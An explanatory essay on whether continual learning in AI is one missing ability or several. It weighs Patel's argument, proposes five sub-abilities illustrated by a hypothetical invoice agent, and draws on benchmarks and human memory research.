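# Continual learning in AI: one missing ability or several?

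## What is the claim that AI systems cannot keep learning after release?

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep adding knowledge and skills throughout its life without losing the old ones. People do this all the time, but the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly do not, or not in the same way. After a developer trains and releases a model, the numbers that store what it learned stay fixed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes how a user may explain something to such a model in one conversation, only for the next to begin with no trace of the explanation unless the system saved a note.

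Researchers often call continual learning a major missing component of modern AI, according to the abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on the subject. Some commentators argue that AI cannot take over most human work without it. Others think the gap is small or will close without special effort. The two camps do not always mean the same thing by "continual learning", and it is an open question whether the term names one ability or several.

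### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A neural network is made of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its output is, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the weights hold whatever the network has learned, so a snapshot of them captures the model's knowledge at that moment, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

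Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's judgements of the answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

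Then the developer releases the model with its weights fixed, or "frozen". Transformer points out that telling the model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Fixing the weights makes sense because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every remark, and well-meaning users would probably make it lose some of its original training. Developers do release new versions, and customers can sometimes fine-tune a model. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets them adjust Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. But a person has to decide to fine-tune the model and prepare the data, because ordinary use does not update the weights.

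A frozen model can still respond to the text in its context window, which is everything it can read at one time, including the conversation so far and any instructions or documents. Context windows have become large. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about two million tokens, or about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. A model given three reports in a company's house style will probably write the fourth in the same style. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it across a broad range of tasks in 2020. It does not change the model's weights, so when the session ends and the window is cleared, as it usually is, the adaptation is lost.

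Products work around this with a harness, the program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and stores its files. The harness often performs retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and copying the relevant passages into the context window. It may also let the model write to an external memory of notes or files. What Claude appears to remember about a user is stored this way, in a database separate from the model. The harness may also let the model load a skill file, a set of written instructions or code for a particular kind of task. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Retrieval from a fixed collection is only lookup, but it becomes a way of learning once the system can add what it has found out to the collection.

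*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning from experience in professional tasks, gives a formula that covers all these cases. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $s$ for everything the harness keeps outside them, $e$ for new experience and $U$ for the procedure that learns from it. Then

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

Ordinary training changes $\theta$. If an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps) has a frozen model, then $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$, and anything it carries from one job to the next must be in $s$. Much of the argument about continual learning is about how much of what a person learns on the job would fit in $s$.

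### Patel's argument of June 2025

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) is the best-known statement of the bottleneck claim. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.) Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, based the essay on perhaps a hundred hours or more of trying to build small tools for the show. Patel wanted language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting, and sometimes help write an essay passage by passage, and rated the results five out of ten.

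Patel was less concerned by the score than by its failure to rise. The show's human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience responded to. Patel thinks people are useful at work mostly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A user who wants a model to improve in this way can only keep rewriting its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong, so that nobody learns to play, however good the notes are.

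Patel did see models learn within a session. When Patel and a model wrote an essay together, the model's first few paragraphs of suggestions were bad, Patel rewrote them, and the later suggestions improved. The improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries preserved only part of what a model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses a long session into a summary, and afterwards it would often undo an optimisation that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reason for it. Patel also considered further reinforcement learning, but thought it a poor match for how people learn, because someone would have to build a separate practice environment for each small part of an editor's job.

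Set out step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Much of a worker's value comes from learning on the job.
2. A released model does not improve in this way, because what it picks up in a session disappears at the end.
3. The available substitutes (better instructions, written summaries, custom reinforcement learning) do not produce comparable improvement.
4. Nothing else about the models makes up for the lack.
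5. Therefore, without progress in continual learning, AI systems will do many separate tasks passably but will not be able to fill whole jobs.

Patel does not state the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it. A system that starts out far better than a new employee might be worth having even if it never improves, and an employer might rearrange the work to suit it.

The second and third steps rest on one person's experience with the models of mid-2025, on editorial tasks that depend heavily on taste. That experience is fair evidence about those tasks, but the saxophone comparison is weaker evidence. It shows that some skills cannot be taught through written notes, but not whether bookkeeping or legal drafting is among them. The beginners in the story have also never touched the instrument, whereas a language model already has a great deal of training before it starts most office work.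 Patel does expect summaries to work better in software engineering, where so much of the work is already text.

Patel expected that if all AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Once such an AI existed, copies working throughout the economy could pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought this system might become superintelligent quite quickly.

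Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the problem was easier than it looked. More than a year later, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still started from the view that agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

### Two meanings of "continual learning"

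The phrase "continual learning" is much older than this debate. In 1989, research showed that training a neural network on a new task could overwrite what it had learned from an earlier one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and for decades it was the central problem of the field known as continual or lifelong learning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines the subject as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time.

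The standard experiment gives a network a series of tasks. Suppose it learns to tell birds apart and then to tell cars apart, and during the second task it can no longer see the pictures of birds, or sees only a few of them. The experimenter wants it to end up good at both. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, write the aim at task $k$ as keeping this sum low:

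$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim \mathcal{D}_i}[\mathcal{L}_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the data for task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures the error on it, so the sum is the expected error over every task so far. The network needs stability to keep what it learned earlier and plasticity to learn something new, and these requirements conflict.

Hou and colleagues argue that this work assumed that learning takes place in a dedicated training stage before release, that the weights hold what the system learns, and that the updates are gradient steps (the small, error-reducing changes to the weights made in ordinary training) on data supplied or collected beforehand. Patel's complaint is about what happens after release, when none of these assumptions has to hold.

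In the current debate, continual learning means getting better through use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls the older framing incomplete and defines the problem as becoming more competent as the world changes. The change may be a new field of work, an outdated fact, a slow trend, or a situation that the agent's own earlier actions altered. Each family of methods compared in the paper coped with some of these changes and did badly on others, so the researchers concluded that continual learning "is not a single capability".

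The newer meaning has roots in the older field. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts that researchers in the 1990s already hoped earlier learning would make later learning easier. Language models made it possible to pursue that hope without changing the model's weights. After GPT-3 showed how much a model could pick up from its context, researchers began in 2023 to build agents with a harness that saves lessons from one session and puts them into the context of the next.

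The distinction between the two meanings matters because a system can succeed in one sense without succeeding in the other. Google's Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, drew wide attention as a step towards continual learning. Google's tests showed that it forgets less, but Transformer notes that they did not show whether it can acquire new skills in real-world settings, which is what Patel was asking for. An agent with a frozen model and a file of notes cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting, because nothing overwrites its weights, but it may still learn nothing useful.

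### Many released systems already learn, by current definitions

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts about capabilities and safety by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, deliberately uses a broad definition. It counts an agent as a continual learner if the agent undergoes "persistent updates during deployment". Whether an agent meets this definition is more or less a yes-or-no question, but how good a continual learner it is varies by degree. That depends on whether the updates happen constantly, how efficiently the agent gains useful knowledge and abilities from them, and whether it keeps the abilities it had.

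The updates can go to five places: the weights, the context window, memory banks (which may hold text or stored neural activations), the harness (which Subramani and colleagues call the scaffold), and the agent's tools. A very long context therefore counts as continual learning, though a weaker form than a lasting change to the weights. The CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md files where coding agents keep instructions and insights from earlier work also count, and *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* lists them as early forms that already exist.

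*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, instead sorts systems by what carries the change. It starts from a frozen system, which treats every query independently, and distinguishes three levels above it.

| Level | What changes with use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1, in-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | ChatGPT within one conversation |
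| CL2, storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations |
| CL3, parameter-based | The system's parameters, such as the model's weights | Across sessions | Cursor's Composer coding model (a borderline case) |

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changes to the weights after release as an area of active research, and products at their third level are rare. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has updated its Composer model by reinforcement learning on customers' coding sessions as often as every five hours. Whether this qualifies is debatable, because Pacchiardi and colleagues are interested in systems that adapt continuously and by themselves, and they exclude new versions from a provider and one-off fine-tuning by a user. Their third level also includes agents that modify their own architecture, so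 an agent that changed the harness around a frozen model could qualify too.

On either scheme, the second step of Patel's argument is no longer true as stated. Widely used products carry information from one session to the next. Claude Cowork and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, have built-in routines for keeping memories and skills, and *Continual Learning Exam* reports that the agent can choose what to retain within those routines. Patel takes account of this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he now argues that an AI forced to rely on written notes between sessions cannot do a whole job as competently as a person. The dispute is now about which kinds of learning these systems have and how well they do each.

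Patel's test case, an AI video editor, shows why the kinds of learning need separating. After six months, the AI is supposed to understand the host's preferences, the channel and what works for the audience as well as a human editor would. A file of notes could plausibly hold the channel's history and a list of the host's dislikes. It is much less clear that notes could give the AI a feel for pacing or help it work out which of forty cuts lost the viewers.

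## Which five abilities does "continual learning" cover?

Patel's imagined video editor has to remember what the host dislikes, edit faster with practice and work out why an episode lost its viewers. A change that improves one of these abilities may not improve the others. They are easier to test in bookkeeping, where an accountant can usually tell whether an entry is right, than in video editing, where people disagree about what makes a good edit.

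Suppose a firm has an agent handle its supplier invoices from January to June. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, schedules the payment, takes up disputes with suppliers and writes a weekly report for the finance manager. At the end of each month, it reconciles the accounts by checking that the firm's records match its suppliers' statements.

In February a packaging supplier shortens its payment terms from 45 days to 30. In April the manager, who used to want a four-page report, starts asking for one page. By June about thirty invoices have led to disputes, most of them over orders that arrived in two deliveries, but nobody has pointed out the pattern. That month an auditor finds that the firm's books have overstated the value of its equipment since January. The agent caused the error by entering some repairs as new equipment, though the auditor doesn't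 trace it that far.

A good employee would learn from all of this and would also get quicker at the monthly reconciliation. The table lists what the agent would have to do to match that employee. A "fresh copy" is the same model and harness with nothing saved from the job.

| Ability | What the agent learns | What teaches it | Over what time | A test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | A particular fact or event: the packaging supplier now allows 30 days | One message | Moments to learn, months to keep | In a new session, ask when the supplier's latest invoice falls due |
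| Skill acquisition | A better way to do a recurring task: reconciling the accounts in fewer steps | Repeated attempts, with quick results | Weeks or months of practice | Give the June agent and a fresh copy the same accounts, and compare steps, cost and errors |
| Consolidation | A general rule behind many cases: split deliveries lead to disputes | Many episodes, none of which states the rule | Months | Remove the records of old disputes, then present a split delivery from a new supplier |
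| Learning from sparse or delayed feedback | Which earlier choice caused a later result: entering repairs as equipment | One finding about work done long before | Five months from action to result | After the audit, see whether the agent changes how it enters repairs and leaves its sound habits alone |
| Preference updating | What the people it serves want now: a one-page report | Requests, corrections and edits | At once, and again whenever the wish changes | Change the wish, and see whether later reports follow it without a reminder |

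### What each test has to rule out

Factual memory is the ability to keep and recall particular new facts and events. A test of it should require more than repetition. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) uses LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about users' past conversations with a chatbot. Some questions require a single fact, and others require the agent to combine several sessions, detect that a fact has changed or put events in order. The benchmark also includes questions about things the user never mentioned, to test whether the agent reports that it lacks the information. The invoice agent should likewise recall that the packaging supplier's terms were 45 days until February and 30 afterwards, and should not invent terms for a supplier that has never stated any.

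Skill acquisition means doing a kind of task better, faster or more cheaply through practice. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) separates it from factual memory in much the same way, contrasting stored evidence about a particular user with "experiential memory", which holds reusable strategies for action. The difficulty in testing for skill is that results can improve for other reasons. Suppose the agent reconciles 60% of accounts without error in January and 90% in June. If a fresh copy gets 85% of the June accounts right, most of the rise came from easier accounts. The useful measure is therefore the gain:

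$$\text{gain} = \text{score with past experience} - \text{same system's score without it}$$

In this case the gain is only 5 points. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, makes this kind of comparison by running matched trials with the agent's persistent storage on and off. It does not count a saved file, or information that merely survives between sessions, as proof that experience helped.

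An agent can also apply a skill to tasks where it doesn't work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a programming agent may learn a repair rule from one type of bug, save it in a shared memory and then receive it as an instruction on other kinds of tasks. Similarly, an invoice agent that learned to match domestic invoices by their totals could wrongly use the same method for invoices in foreign currency. A test of skill should therefore include some similar tasks where the new method is wrong.

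Consolidation turns many separate experiences into lasting general knowledge. The agent has to work out which disputes belong together and what they have in common, which no single dispute can show. The test removes the old records because an agent that could reread all thirty might find the pattern again each time without retaining it. An employer might accept that if the records stayed short enough to reread.

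Learning from sparse or delayed feedback means learning when results are rare, late or hard to trace to a particular action. Much of an agent's feedback is prompt. For example, it can check whether the figures agree at the end of a reconciliation. *Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that agents with frozen weights get enough feedback from their ordinary work to learn from it. The audit is harder to learn from because it gives one finding about thousands of decisions. The agent has to work out which earlier actions caused that finding, a problem called credit assignment. A complete log of January would list every action the agent took without identifying the one that went wrong.

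This ability fits the list less neatly than the rest because it is defined by the kind of signal, while the others are defined mostly by what is learned. An audit, for example, could in principle correct a fact, a skill or a general rule. The ability still needs its own test, since an agent may learn well from immediate corrections but be unable to learn from late ones.

Preference updating means changing behaviour as the agent learns what the people it serves want, or as their wishes change. Some of it looks like factual memory, because the agent can write down that the manager wants one page. But if the manager never says so and just deletes three pages before passing the report on, the agent has to infer the wish from the edits. It also has to judge how far the wish extends, since the auditor may still need all four pages. Accounting knowledge can't settle the right length, because one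 page is correct only as long as the manager wants it.

### Passing one test and failing another

An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. One that saves the supplier's message will pay on the right day in June, but it may still reconcile the accounts as slowly as it did in January. Another might learn a faster procedure but lose the message. An agent that remembers all thirty disputes perfectly could still fail to warn about the next split delivery. If it did spot that pattern, it might respond to the audit by checking every invoice twice, which takes time and leaves the repairs in the wrong account. An agent that traced the error might explain the correction at such length that the manager's report went back to four pages.

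These cases are easy to imagine, which shows that the tests measure different things, but it takes experiments to find out whether real systems can pass one test and fail another. The clearest evidence concerns consolidation. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had the model write general lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles and revise the lessons after each one. After ten rounds, the model solved only a little over half of the puzzles when given the lessons. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have made the lessons worse.

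In a longer run of such puzzles, Zhang and colleagues let some agents choose between keeping raw records and writing lessons. These agents mostly kept the records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. So current models can be good at using stored episodes but poor at generalising from them. The opposite also occurs when a newly released model has learned a vast amount of general knowledge from its training text but cannot recall yesterday's conversation, although it gained that knowledge before release rather than during use.

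An agent can also remember an experience but fail to revise it when things change. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could rarely complete without experience from an earlier task. When that experience was still valid, they succeeded in 97–100% of runs. When it was out of date, success fell to 46% after one earlier task and to 26% after ten. In at least 95% of runs, their first attempt contained the right content, such as the right participants, so they had not forgotten the details. The more old experience they had, the more they relied on it. This is a reason to test the invoice agent on changed terms and wishes after months of the old ones, when the old habit is strongest.

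According to *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), an earlier benchmark called MemoryAgentBench tested accurate retrieval, learning during use, understanding of long material and the handling of conflicting information. No system excelled at all four, but that would also be true if every system were mediocre at everything. To support dividing continual learning into separate abilities, an experiment has to find systems that are good at one and bad at another.

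### Storage and retrieval

Other researchers divide these abilities differently. *Continual Learning Exam* builds its tasks around five forms of knowledge, one of which includes users' preferences. The most widely discussed alternative is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a theory of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Its framework has ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in, consolidate and keep new information from recent experience. Another is long-term memory retrieval, the fluency and precision with which a system accesses what it knows.

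GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. A model can do the retrieval tests using what it learned before release. In these tests it must, for example, list uses for a pencil within a minute or avoid inventing details about a campaign that Napoleon never fought. The storage tests present something new and check whether the model remembers it in a new session, often after 48 hours or a week of other experience.

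In this scheme, storage covers facts, procedures and preferences. The test items include a phone number, a set of steps for cleaning a dataset, and a user's wish to sign formal emails one way and emails to a partner another way. None of the storage tests measures whether the system gets faster with practice, finds a rule that nobody stated, or learns from a result that arrives months later. Neither a zero nor a perfect ten on storage therefore shows whether a system has those abilities.

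Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott nevertheless treat storage and continual learning as the same thing in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They think one breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models may be enough to achieve it. The essay *Continual Learning* replies that a system which reads and writes facts in a memory is not yet learning continually, because it must also generalise from its experiences and adapt to a changing world. The essay is right in the invoice example, because an agent could recall every message it had received and still pass only the first test in the table.

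Researchers also disagree about whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools such as internet search during the storage tests, and regard long context windows and retrieval from databases as ways of masking a weakness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They accept that a better harness will then make a model seem more intelligent. Testing the whole system is more useful for the invoice agent, because the firm cares whether the supplier is paid on time, not whether the date was in the weights or in a file. Testing the model alone still helps show what would happen if the file became too large to search well.

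Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, and recommend also reporting a system's score on each ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat checklist, on which a system that retains nothing between sessions loses only a tenth of the marks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows that the result depends heavily on how the scores are averaged. GPT-5's two retrieval scores, 67 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts, have an ordinary average of 33.5, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is close to zero. Averaging five scores for the invoice agent would raise the same problem. An agent that did well on four tests but ignored every change of terms would have a respectable average even though the firm would still pay late.

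### A model of the world and knowledge of its present state

A short post, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, draws a different distinction, between a model's "world model", its general understanding of how things work, and its "world state", an up-to-date grasp of the situation it is in. In the post's hypothetical example, Anthropic collects records of successful coding sessions, trains its next model on them and releases a new version every month. This would improve the world model but would not provide a world state, which the post locates in the working data that a model computes from its current context. The post concludes that monthly retraining would produce strong coding agents but could not fully automate jobs.

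For the invoice agent, the supplier's new terms and what the manager currently wants are part of the world state. The rule about split deliveries is part of the world model, as is most of the skill of reconciling accounts. A model trained on thousands of firms' invoices might well learn that split deliveries cause disputes, but it would not learn that this packaging supplier changed its terms in February. The distinction is useful because updates to the world model can wait for the next release, while updates to the world state cannot.

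The post's conclusion about jobs is less well supported, because the post reports no experiment and leaves out the harness, whose files can store the state of the world between sessions. Monthly retraining combined with good notes might cover more of a job than either alone.

### Are the five really separate?

These abilities depend on one another. Consolidation needs stored episodes to work on, practice improves a skill only if feedback lets the agent tell good attempts from bad ones, and a preference is of little use if the agent soon forgets it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* treats memory, consolidation and feedback as parts of one coupled system, in which the results of tasks also change how the agent manages its memory. *Real AGI*, a post that lists four kinds of learning modelled on human memory systems, argues that each makes the others work better. Hendrycks and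 colleagues and Burnell and colleagues test abilities separately, but they also say that the abilities depend on one another.

The objection is correct, but one ability can depend on another and still be separate from it. An agent cannot consolidate episodes it never kept, for example, but it can keep episodes for years without consolidating them. A fair test of one ability therefore has to supply whatever that ability depends on. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving the model correct solutions, which ruled out bad experience as the cause of its failure. Someone testing the invoice agent on the audit could likewise give it a full log of January, so that a failure would point to credit assignment rather than a missing record.

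The division into five abilities is useful only if real systems can have one ability without another and different abilities need different fixes. Some of the proposed fixes do differ. Hou and colleagues describe stores of memories and libraries of skills as separate ways for an agent to learn without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw episodes and consolidating only at chosen moments, while *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* focuses on deciding which tasks should use each skill. None of these alone would connect an auditor's finding in June with an entry made in January. But if a single change, such as training the weights every night on the day's work, raised all five scores, people who describe continual learning as one missing ability would be right for practical purposes.

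## Does research on human memory support the division?

Psychologists have spent about seventy years finding out which kinds of learning people can lose while keeping others. Much of their evidence comes from patients with brain damage, some of whom forget a conversation within minutes yet get better at a task from one day to the next.

### The kinds of human memory

Researchers first divide memory by how long it lasts. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. It keeps about four to seven items for seconds or minutes, according to *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*. Long-term memory holds whatever lasts longer, and *Memory and Brain Systems* (Squire, 2009) divides it into declarative and nondeclarative memory.

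Declarative memory covers facts and events that a person can consciously recall. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving divided it into episodic memory, for particular experiences, and semantic memory, for general knowledge. An accountant uses episodic memory to recall last June's meeting with the auditor, and semantic memory to say what an audit is. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* uses "remember" for episodes and "know" for facts.

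Nondeclarative memory shows only in what a person does. It includes skills, such as riding a bicycle, and habits, which people acquire gradually through feedback. It also includes priming, in which a recent encounter with something makes it easier to recognise or name. People name common objects about a tenth of a second faster if they have recently seen them. The simplest form is conditioning. For example, a person can learn to blink at a tone that has often come just before a puff of air.

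One event can leave both kinds of memory. In Squire's example, a child who is knocked down by a large dog may grow up with a clear memory of that day and also a fear of dogs, which feels like part of their personality rather than a memory.

### H.M. and the mirror

The most famous patient in this research is H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon cut out part of the medial temporal lobe on each side of his brain to relieve severe epilepsy. The operation removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep inside that lobe, and afterwards H.M. forgot new events almost as soon as they were over.

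The psychologist Brenda Milner first met H.M. in 1955. In a summary published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2013), she recalls that he could retain information only by constantly repeating it to himself, and lost anything non-verbal in about 30 seconds. Yet his IQ had risen since the operation, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures. He also kept his childhood memories, so Squire concludes that the missing structures cannot be where memories are ultimately stored.

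Milner then asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although on the last attempt he did not know he had ever done the task before. He still had the skill nearly a year later.

This is a single dissociation, in which damage spoils one ability and spares another. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains that it is weak evidence for two separate systems because the spared task may be easier. A single, badly weakened memory system might still be enough for mirror drawing but not for recall. To rule that out, researchers need patients who can recall but fail at mirror drawing.

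### What a double dissociation proves

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, found such patients. They used a game in which players see one, two or three tarot cards from a set of four and predict rain or sunshine. Two of the cards, one for each outcome, are right 75% of the time, and the other two are right only 57% of the time. Because the same cards can come before either outcome, remembering a particular round helps little, and players have to learn the odds gradually.

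Patients with amnesia learned the game normally but remembered very little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum, another structure deep in the brain, remembered the training but did not learn the game. This double dissociation means that recall and gradual learning must depend on at least partly different things, because if one task were just a harder version of the other, damage could not impair only the easier one. Squire reports the same pattern in rats, where damage to the hippocampus's main fibre bundle impaired one task and damage to part of the striatum impaired the other.

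Nondeclarative memory also has parts that can be impaired separately. According to *When Alcoholism Affects Memory Functions*, Alzheimer's disease often impairs priming but leaves skill learning normal, and Huntington's disease does the reverse.

A double dissociation does not show how many memory systems there are, that they work separately in a healthy brain, or that each task measures only one thing. The weather game probably measures more than one. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* notes that the amnesic patients had no deficit "at least during the first 50 trials", which leaves open how they performed later. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, gave 22 young adults a version with cartoon sea animals in place of the cards. Most of them relied first on the animals that predicted best, instead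 of combining all the odds as the original theory assumed. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues conclude that a player's overall score cannot show which kind of learning produced it.

Brain scans also support the division. Squire reports that when researchers changed the game so that players could memorise the answers, activity appeared in the medial temporal lobe instead of the striatum. Similarly, if the invoice agent reconciles the June accounts faster than the January ones, the time alone does not show whether it has a better method or has looked up old answers.

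H.M.'s case is less clear-cut than textbooks suggest. After his death, researchers found that about half of his hippocampal tissue had survived and that he had a small frontal lobe injury. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* also raises the question of how he improved without a conscious strategy, since people's unconscious corrections at first make their movements worse when a mirror reverses what they see. The case for separate systems no longer depends on him, because evidence from the rat experiments and the Parkinson's patients supports it independently.

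### Why the brain might need a fast learner and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly offered a reason for the brain to store new events in one place and general knowledge in another. Their account, complementary learning systems theory, starts from catastrophic forgetting, which occurs even in very small networks.

Suppose a network predicts how many days each supplier allows for payment. It describes a supplier by three features $x$ (is a supplier, is the packaging firm, is the paper firm), each either 1 or 0, and multiplies them by three weights $w$ to get its prediction $y = w \cdot x$. Both firms allow 45 days, and the weights are $(45, 0, 0)$. Then the packaging firm changes to 30. If $t$ is the correct answer and $\eta$ is a small step size, ordinary training changes the weights by

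$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - y)\,x,$$

and the prediction for any other supplier $x'$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta y' = \eta\,(t - y)\,(x \cdot x').$$

The last factor is the number of features the two suppliers share. The packaging firm is $(1,1,0)$ and the paper firm is $(1,0,1)$, so they share one. Training on the packaging firm alone produces the weights $(37.5, -7.5, 0)$. The network now correctly predicts 30 days for the packaging firm, but it predicts 37.5 days for the paper firm, whose terms never changed.

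One remedy is to represent the suppliers with no shared features. Learning about one then cannot disturb the other, but the network has no basis for a prediction about a new supplier. The other remedy is to keep the shared feature and train on the two suppliers alternately, in small steps. The weights then settle at $(40, -10, 5)$, which gives 30 for packaging, 45 for paper and a reasonable first guess of 40 for a new supplier. But this takes many repetitions, and the old examples have to be available.

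According to the theory, the brain uses both remedies.

1. The hippocampus stores a new event at once. It gives even similar events distinct patterns of activity, which *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems* calls pattern separation, so they do not overwrite one another.
2. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns in small steps. Its patterns overlap, which lets it capture what many events have in common.
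3. During sleep, rest or recall, the hippocampus reactivates stored events. This replay mixes the new with the old, so the cortex can learn the new event without losing what it knew.
4. After enough repetitions the cortex can produce the memory without much help from the hippocampus.

Word learning shows why the slow system would not be enough on its own. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes a network with a large vocabulary that cannot quickly learn another word without damaging its knowledge of the others. People can learn at least some aspects of a new word quickly, so they must have something besides a network of this kind.

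The theory also explains why H.M. kept his childhood memories. Squire reports that damage to the hippocampus usually impairs memories formed in the 30 days or so before the damage in animals, and in the few years before it in people, while older memories survive. H.M. could also draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the operation. He had walked through its rooms thousands of times, which is the kind of repetition a slow learning system needs, though tissue that survived the operation may have helped.

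The evidence for replay is suggestive but less complete. When rats run along a track, cells in the hippocampus fire in a certain order, and they fire in the same order again during deep sleep, along with matching activity in the cortex. Squire cautioned in 2009 that researchers had seen this mostly in well-trained animals on fixed tracks and had not clearly linked it to consolidation. In people, electrical stimulation that lengthened deep sleep also reduced forgetting of word pairs. But sleep might help simply because people take in nothing new that could interfere with what they have learned.

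*Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems* reports brain scans of adults who had learned new words in their own language. The faster they named an item, the more they used the brain's language areas and the less they used areas for episodic memory. Complementary learning systems theory predicts this pattern if knowledge gradually moves into the cortex.

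Later work has softened the contrast between fast and slow learning. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes that the cortex can consolidate a memory rapidly when it fits something the person already knows. The small network behaves similarly, because a fact close to its existing prediction produces a small error and disturbs little. According to *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*, the hippocampus also seems capable of some abstraction. A rival account, multiple trace theory, holds that recalling an event creates more traces of it in the hippocampus, so some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life.

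### Doubts about separate systems

Some researchers think the standard classification divides memory incorrectly. *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories* cites evidence that people can form and retrieve memories of episodes without being aware of it, and that they use the hippocampus to do so. Awareness would then be a poor way to tell the systems apart. The paper favours a model that distinguishes memory systems by how fast they store memories, whether those memories are flexible or rigid, and whether they hold single items or associations between items. This model still has several systems, but it puts conscious and unconscious memories of an episode in the same one.

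Researchers also disagree about how many memory systems humans have. *Memory and Self* lists five long-term systems, including a separate one for perception. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* accepts double dissociations as the strongest evidence from patients for separate systems, but argues that the hippocampus and the front of the brain contribute to so many tasks that the traditional boundaries between systems are unclear.

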